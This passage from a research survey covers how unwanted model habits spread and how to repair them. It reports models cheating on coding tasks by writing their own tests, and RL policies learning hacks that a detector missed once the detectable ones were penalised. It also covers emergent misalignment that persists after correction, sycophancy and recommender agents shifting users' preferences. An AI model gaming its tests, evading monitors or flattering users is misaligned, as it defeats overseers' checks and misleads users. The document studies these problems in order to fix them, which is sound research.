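When the second round was the model's first exposure to goblins, its effect stayed almost entirely within the prompt used in training. After a general round, the same training raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46% to 68%. Reusing goblin-filled responses as ordinary fine-tuning data may have had the same effect as the general round, making the next model more likely to show a personality's quirks outside that personality. This is a guess based on small models, but it suggests that filtering the data could help keep quirks from spreading as well as remove a few odd words.

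Zhao and colleagues explain these results with a default persona, the character a model adopts when no instructions specify one, which they think also influences its behaviour under other prompts. If so, the effects of training should spread to other prompts when training changes this persona, but not when it takes place under a very different one. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's hidden state from its default. Across four behaviours and 15 prompts, greater distance went with less spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger one. Distance therefore helps identify risky prompts but predicts the exact amount of spread poorly.

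The account also suggests a preventive measure, which is to penalize the model for changing how it responds with no system prompt. When the researchers added this penalty, the goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly.

They then tried a version of it in reinforcement learning, on coding problems with a loophole that let the model write its own test. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 50% of responses under the training prompt and 54% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% of responses under each of the four prompts tested. Its accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training. The standard drift penalty at the same weight also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

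The prompt against cheating failed, which suggests that instructions like the one in Codex may also fail, since they leave the learned tendency in the weights. The penalty succeeded, but the researchers applied it while the model was still learning, so this is weaker evidence that it could repair a model afterwards. The penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and if that behaviour already includes the habit, the penalty will help to preserve it.

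### Training the tendency out

When a model has already learned to behave badly, developers can train it on better behaviour. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too.

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on equal parts bad medical advice and harmless chat. On a set of open questions, 28.5% of its coherent answers were then misaligned. Epifano continued the training for 107 steps with one of three sets of 1,712 examples:

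| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Corrected answers to the harmful examples' questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

Ordinary chat, unrelated to medicine, removed about half of the problem. Good medical answers removed nearly all of it, and it made no clear difference whether they covered the same questions as the bad ones. The model's medical advice also improved, though it remained 10 to 13 points below the original model's on a 100-point scale.

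Deleting harmful examples before training did much less. When Epifano deleted half of them, the rate fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, but when a language model rewrote the same half as correct advice, it fell to 14.1%. The other half stayed in the data, so the result is weak evidence about a filter that catches everything. It suggests that developers who can't find every bad example should replace the ones they find instead of deleting them. For goblins, that would mean keeping the filtered responses and rewriting their metaphors.

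Epifano leaves open whether the further training removed the tendency or only suppressed it. *Conditional misalignment* gives some reason to suspect suppression. It fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made the model misaligned on ordinary questions, and then trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless chat responses. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test. They were about ten times as common as on that test when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training.

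Even after the tenfold increase, the rate of misaligned answers was only 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave none under the same prompt, so a little misalignment remained. Mixing the good and bad examples from the start was much less effective. Models trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. This result is more worrying for a developer who reuses an old model's outputs, because diluting bad examples with good ones can make a habit disappear from general tests while leaving it strong in the settings where it began.

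One possible response is to include those settings in the good examples. *ContextLift* (2026) treats the remaining misalignment as a false association between a context and bad behaviour. Its method takes scene-setting phrases from the suspect data, such as a sentence about the user's circumstances, and adds them to harmless requests with good answers. The model then sees good behaviour in contexts where it had seen only bad behaviour. Developers don't need to know which of the original examples are harmful. For the support assistant, this would mean adding correct replies to customers who are confident but wrong, since generic politeness training might never cover that situation.

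### Telling persistence from reintroduction

A habit that survives a repair looks the same from outside as one that a proxy has brought back. Developers need to know which they have, because the first calls for more training on good behaviour and the second for another look at the reward. They could find out by running three smaller training experiments, each of which includes only one possible cause:

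1. Take the old model and train it on clean data with no reward. If the habit stays, the weights carried it.
2. Take a copy saved before the flawed reward and train it on the old model's outputs, again with no reward. If the habit appears, the data carried it.
3. Take the same early copy and train it on clean data with the corrected reward. If the habit grows, the reward still favours it, directly or through a proxy.

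More than one of these can be positive. The clean data should come from an unrelated model, since subliminal learning can pass on a trait through text that never mentions it. The early copy's rate of the habit is also an essential baseline, because some tendencies predate all of this training. As Epifano recounts, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the fine-tuning documents that seemed most responsible for seven behaviours of the open model OLMo 3. For six of the behaviours, this worked no better than removing documents at random. They suggested that fine-tuning had brought out behaviours the model already had.

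The timing of a habit is easier to measure and often informative. A leftover habit should be strongest when developers withdraw the reward, then stay level or fade. A habit that comes back through the reward should grow as training continues, possibly in a form that was rare before.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a clear case of the second kind. Its training rewarded both the intended behaviour and a hack, and a detector could recognise only some forms of the hack. In some settings, ordinary training produced only the detectable forms. When the researchers penalised those, the policies hacked at a high rate in ways the detector missed. These undetected hacks can't have been left over from earlier training on the hack, because ordinary training in those settings had not produced them. The policies learned them because training still rewarded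 hacking but now penalised the easier forms.

A useful test for the goblins would be to count creature words and other whimsical metaphors in the output of a model trained entirely after the repair. If both have fallen to the level of the models before GPT-5.1, the old reward and the reused data were probably the whole problem. If the goblins are gone but the model now uses other whimsical metaphors in their place, such as wizards, some part of its training still rewards the same style of joke. If the goblins persist, the three experiments would show where to look, starting with whether the new model inherited its weights or training examples from an old one.

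## Blocking causes instead of correlations

Swapping "goblin" for a plain noun and scoring the response again tests whether the word itself affects the score. Most of the repairs described so far rely instead on correlations in a fixed set of responses. A causal repair requires the score to stay the same when only the forbidden feature changes.

### Invariance and zero correlation

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this requirement a precise form. Let Z be the forbidden feature and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. Counterfactual invariance means that the predictor's output, f, is the same for every such version of the text:

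f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Changing Z also changes whatever Z causes, so the condition depends on a causal graph. In the support example, warmth (W) and agreement (A) have a correlation of 0.6, and at least two graphs could explain it:

- Style → W and style → A. Some replies have a friendlier style, which makes them both warmer and more agreeable. Adding an endorsement to a finished reply leaves its warmth alone.
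- A → W. Endorsing what the customer said is part of what makes a reply sound warm. Adding one standard deviation of agreement adds 0.6 of warmth.

Both graphs can produce identical data. The table shows how much each reward changes when someone raises a reply's agreement by one standard deviation.

| Reward | Covariance with A | Change if style causes both | Change if agreement causes warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
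| C + 0.5A + 0.2W | 0.62 | +0.50 | +0.62 |
| C + 0.5W | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| C + 0.2W | 0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |
| C + 0.2W − 0.12A | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |

If style causes both features, the reward with zero covariance is the only repaired one that fails, because it deducts 0.12 for the endorsement itself. If agreement causes warmth instead, that reward is the only one that passes. The company cannot tell from its existing data which graph is right, but it could find out by having writers add endorsements to a sample of replies and asking new raters how warm the results sound.

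Invariance also permits rewards that increase agreement indirectly. If style causes both warmth and agreement, C + 0.5W passes the invariance test, even though 0.3 of its weight on warmth comes from agreement. Training on this reward still makes the policy agree with customers more, as a side effect of pursuing warmth.

Nobody observes the same reply with and without its agreement, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that developers can check in ordinary data. When raters read a reply and then score it, the text causes the label. If a hidden factor also links Z to the label in this case, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z. When a reviewer chooses a star rating and then explains it, the label causes the text, and the output must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that a predictor is invariant.

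Using the wrong penalty can backfire. In one experiment, a model predicted from Amazon reviews whether a product was clothing. A product's category influences what reviewers write, and the penalty suited to the opposite causal direction made the predictions more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tests both kinds of penalty on reward models, applying one across all responses and the other separately within the chosen and rejected responses.

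The theory also assumes that the parts of the text Z does not influence are statistically independent of Z. Warmth breaks this assumption if style causes both features. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method then discards more than it needs to. In the support example, it would impose the unnecessary −0.12A.

### A disparity that the labels do not contain

Borrowed weight has a causal description too. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, compare the gap between two groups in a model's predictions, Ŷ, with the gap in the labels, Y, that it learned from. For groups a₀ and a₁, the introduced total variation is

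|E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|.

A positive value means that the model has increased the disparity, which can happen even when the labels contain no disparity. In one of their examples, a model uses an initial test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women are equally talented and pass the final test equally often, but 10% of talented women fail the initial test, while no talented men do. The predictor that minimizes squared error gives women scores that average 4 percentage points lower than men's.

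For squared error and for cross-entropy, the loss that reward models minimise, an optimal predictor can introduce a disparity only if three conditions hold:

1. An input that helps to predict the label is statistically connected to the trait.
2. The trait is not itself an input.
3. The trait would still help to predict the label once the model has its other inputs.

The music example has the graph sex → initial test ← talent → final test. Sex and talent are unrelated in general, but among people who failed the initial test, women are more likely than men to be talented. Sex therefore helps interpret the initial test result, and a model given sex as an input no longer introduces a disparity. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a disparity. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met them, and 16% had an introduced disparity above 0.01.

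All-or-nothing decisions can make small gaps much larger. Suppose 51% of maths graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test, and 80% of male applicants studied maths while 80% of female applicants studied statistics. Men pass 1.2 percentage points more often than women. A model that predicts probabilities reproduces this gap, but a model that must predict pass or fail predicts that every maths graduate passes and every statistics graduate fails, which widens the gap to 60 points. A policy trained with a very weak drift penalty behaves similarly, because it gives almost all its probability to whichever response scores slightly higher.

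In the example closest to the support company, human reviewers consider degrees in mathematics and statistics equally good and give both a base score of 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model that sees only the degree learns to score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4. The effect of gender through choice of degree is zero in the human scores but 0.72 in the model's. An auditor who had accepted choice of degree as a fair way for gender to affect scores would find nothing wrong with this model.

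The causal definition of proxy discrimination doesn't specify which variables are proxies, so the analyst has to decide. Ashurst and colleagues suggest using this kind of amplified effect as evidence. They also warn that constraining a model to reduce an effect along an unfair path could move that effect to a path the designers consider fair. The support company had the same problem when it left out agreement and the weight on warmth rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

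### Scoring an agent as if a route were closed

A recommender system can raise its score by changing its users' preferences. Suppose a user clicks on 60% of cooking articles and 50% of outrage articles, and seeing one outrage article raises the outrage rate to 80%. Over two articles, showing outrage twice gives 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 expected clicks, while showing cooking twice gives 1.2. An agent that maximises clicks will therefore show outrage, because the first outrage article makes the user more likely to click on the second.

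Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call preferences like these a delicate state, meaning that they are hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. An agent has an incentive to control such a state, Z, if the causal graph contains a path from its action through Z to its reward. The researchers cut this path in the calculation that scores the agent. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, π the policy for later actions and U the total reward. The path-specific objective is, up to a constant,

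U(π, a, Z_ā),

where Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been under the default action. The agent gets credit for everything its action achieves except what it achieves by changing Z.

In the example, suppose the default is to show cooking, which doesn't change the user's tastes. Showing outrage twice is now worth only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the agent shows cooking.

However, the user's tastes can still change as a side effect. If the user already clicks on 65% of outrage articles, showing outrage twice earns an expected 1.3 clicks even with tastes held fixed. The agent shows it because the user likes it now, and the user's taste for outrage still rises to 80%. The agent can also take advantage of a change that has already happened. In the paper's simplest example, a person standing beside a river blocks an agent's short route to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while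 an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short route.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Three versions of the objective slowed this drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

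The method depends on several assumptions:

- The designers know the causal graph, including which variables belong in it.
- They can work out what would have happened under the default action. Experiments cannot establish this for effects over several time steps, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.
- They can observe the delicate state, at least partly.
- The state is stable, meaning that influence the agent has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm.

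The recommender simulation violates the stability assumption, which is why the drift continued.

For the support assistant, the forbidden path runs from the reply, through the customer's feeling of being endorsed, to the thumbs-up click. In the earlier example where clicks measured only that feeling, deleting agreement still left a reward for staying silent about the customer's mistake. A path-specific objective would give every reply in that example the same value. This would remove the reward for silence without anyone having to list silence as a proxy, because every way of making the customer feel endorsed passes through the same variable.

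This is an advantage over deleting features, but the company would have to measure how strongly customers feel endorsed and estimate how they would click if that feeling were held fixed. This is easier for a single reply than for a long sequence of recommendations, because experiments can identify effects over one time step. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe.

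### Changing who is asking

Researchers who cannot draw a full causal graph can edit the text directly. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Following a policy written with domain experts, a language model labeled 1,737 pairs as requiring the same answer and 379 as requiring different ones, for example because a health risk differed between the groups. It labeled the rest as pairs where either approach was acceptable.

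The researchers tested a Skywork reward model on the pairs that called for the same answer, scoring identical responses under both versions of each prompt. On average, scores were 0.24 points higher under the white version than under the Black version, and 0.24 points higher under the male version than under the female one. A constant gap would not affect training, which compares responses to the same prompt. But responses also earned a bonus under the version of the prompt they were written for, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, which rewards a policy for tailoring its answers to the group.

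Ordinary reinforcement learning made a 4-billion-parameter model more helpful but also more biased. Demir and colleagues tried four fixes. The one that worked best in open-ended tests takes the responses written for one group, swaps the demographic words, and scores them under the other group's prompt. It then adjusts the training reward to close any gap in average score. All four slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. One of them, which averaged each response's scores under the two prompts, led the model to add whole paragraphs of unrequested demographic commentary. The researchers suspect that such commentary scored well under both prompts.

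A similar design suggests a better target for sycophancy than invariance to agreement. The company could keep the replies fixed and change what the customer believes. Let x and x′ be prompts in which the customer guesses two years and three years, and let y₁ and y₂ be replies that give the two figures. The requirement is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂).

The correct reply should outscore incorrect ones by the same margin whatever the customer guessed. A reward for agreement breaks this rule, but a reward for correctness satisfies it because the length of the warranty does not depend on the guess. Unlike a penalty on all agreement, the rule does not punish the assistant for agreeing with customers who are right. It needs exceptions, though, because whether the assistant should tell a customer he is mistaken does depend on his guess.

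### Editing one attribute of a reply

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited the responses instead. In *RewardExplainer*, they trained a language model to describe what a reward model seems to favour. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, they identified six suspect habits, including padding, polished wording and precise-sounding uncertainty. They then took pairs from human preference data and had GPT-4o add one of these habits to the worse response, leaving the better one unchanged. Further training on these pairs should teach a reward model that the habit does not make up for lower quality.

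The table compares the original reward models with versions trained on either ordinary preference data or the same amount of edited data. The scores come from RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

| Reward model | All hacks: original | Ordinary data | Edited pairs | Sycophancy: original | Ordinary data | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
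| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

Edited pairs gave the best overall result for all three models, but ordinary data alone achieved 60–71% of the improvement. Resistance to sycophancy improved in two models and fell in the third. The six habits don't include agreeing with a user's mistakes, and the method, like any repair that works from a list, targets only the habits on its list. The tests also score fixed text, not the output of a trained policy.

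The edited pairs add the habit only to the worse response, so they teach the reward model to penalise the habit. Invariance requires the model to ignore it. The original data may favour the habit enough to cancel this penalty, but that is not guaranteed. Adding the habit to the better response equally often would bring the design closer to invariance.

Changing only one attribute is also hard. Language models that judged a sample of the team's test edits rated them above 9 out of 10 on average, but some of the published examples change more than they should. One edit was supposed to make a reply answer the question before giving context. The question was why cattle can fly, and the original reply contradicted itself about whether they have wings. The edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, which put the answer first but also made it clear and correct, and the score rose by 2.7 points.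 When a similar edit moved the answer to the end of a reply that was already correct, the score fell by only 1.3 points.

Another edit adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast, which nothing in the prompt supports. A reward model trained on that pair could learn to penalize invented numbers instead of the style. The score changed in the expected direction, both when an edit added the feature and when an edit removed it, for only 38–48% of the explanations that He and colleagues' fully trained models proposed.

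Simple rules make edits more predictable but miss more cues. The word swaps that Demir and colleagues used leave names and indirect cues unchanged, and can alter words that describe someone other than the person in question. Agreement is even harder to change on its own, because changing whether a reply endorses a factual claim usually changes whether the reply is true.

### Whether the data can identify the right features

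Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, try to recover the legitimate features without editing any text. They assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and response. Some factors, Z_S, vary with a measured stand-in for the bias, S, such as length or a particular phrase. The rest, Z_C, are independent of S. A model that fits the data while keeping its estimate of Z_C independent of S will recover all the information in Z_C and nothing else, provided that:

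- the text determines the hidden factors exactly, and
- any event that depends on Z_S changes in probability between at least two values of S.

The proof is by contradiction. If the estimate contained part of Z_S, some event defined by the estimate would depend on Z_S. The probability of that event would then have to change with S, which contradicts the estimate's independence from S.

A second theorem doesn't require measuring the bias. Suppose one rater's scores depend on factors 1 to 4 and another's on factors 3 to 5. If scores are linear in the factors, raters' weights vary enough, and some other conditions hold, one can identify the shared factors, 3 and 4, from the data. These are the legitimate factors if every rater uses all the legitimate factors and no spurious factor influences every rater.

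Lamparth and colleagues seem to contradict both theorems. They argue that no amount of preference data alone can fully separate spurious features from relevant ones. Correlations would be enough to separate them only if the data covered enough combinations of features, no causal effects cancelled each other out, and no hidden factor influenced both the features and the true reward. Otherwise, developers need interventions or other outside information.

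The apparent disagreement arises because Ng and colleagues use information that a pooled set of comparisons doesn't contain. Their first theorem uses measurements of S and treats everything independent of S as legitimate. Their second uses each rater's scores separately and relies on an assumption about which factors the raters share. Ng and colleagues say that hidden factors are generally unidentifiable without assumptions, and that nobody could distinguish a spurious factor that influences every rater from a legitimate one.

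Both theorems rest on assumptions that are doubtful for sycophancy. When most customers are right, correctness correlates with agreement, so if S is agreement, correctness would not qualify as legitimate under the first theorem. The second theorem fails if every rater likes agreement at least a little, because agreement is then a shared factor.

The experiments test only the first approach. Ng and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests an answer and added "Yes, you are right" to some responses, more often to correct ones than incorrect ones. They then varied how strongly the phrase correlated with correctness in the test data. In the worst case, their reward model chose the better response 63% of the time, compared with 54% for the method from *Beyond Reward Hacking* and 47% for an ordinary reward model. This is a clear improvement, but still not far above guessing. If the two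 kinds of prompt were equally common, the phrase appeared in 40% of correct training responses and 10% of incorrect ones. Correctness was therefore not independent of S, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also separates causal from non-causal factors. On maths problems, the average reward from its reward model barely changed with answer length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). This measures the association between length and reward in those answers, not how the reward would change if a policy padded one of them.

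The support company could supply some of the missing information by hiding the customer's guess from some of its raters. A rater who sees only the question and the reply cannot reward the reply for matching the guess, unless the reply reveals it. This would meet the second theorem's requirement that agreement not influence every rater. However, these raters also couldn't judge whether a reply corrects the customer's mistake clearly and politely, so the theorem would exclude that skill from the legitimate factors too.
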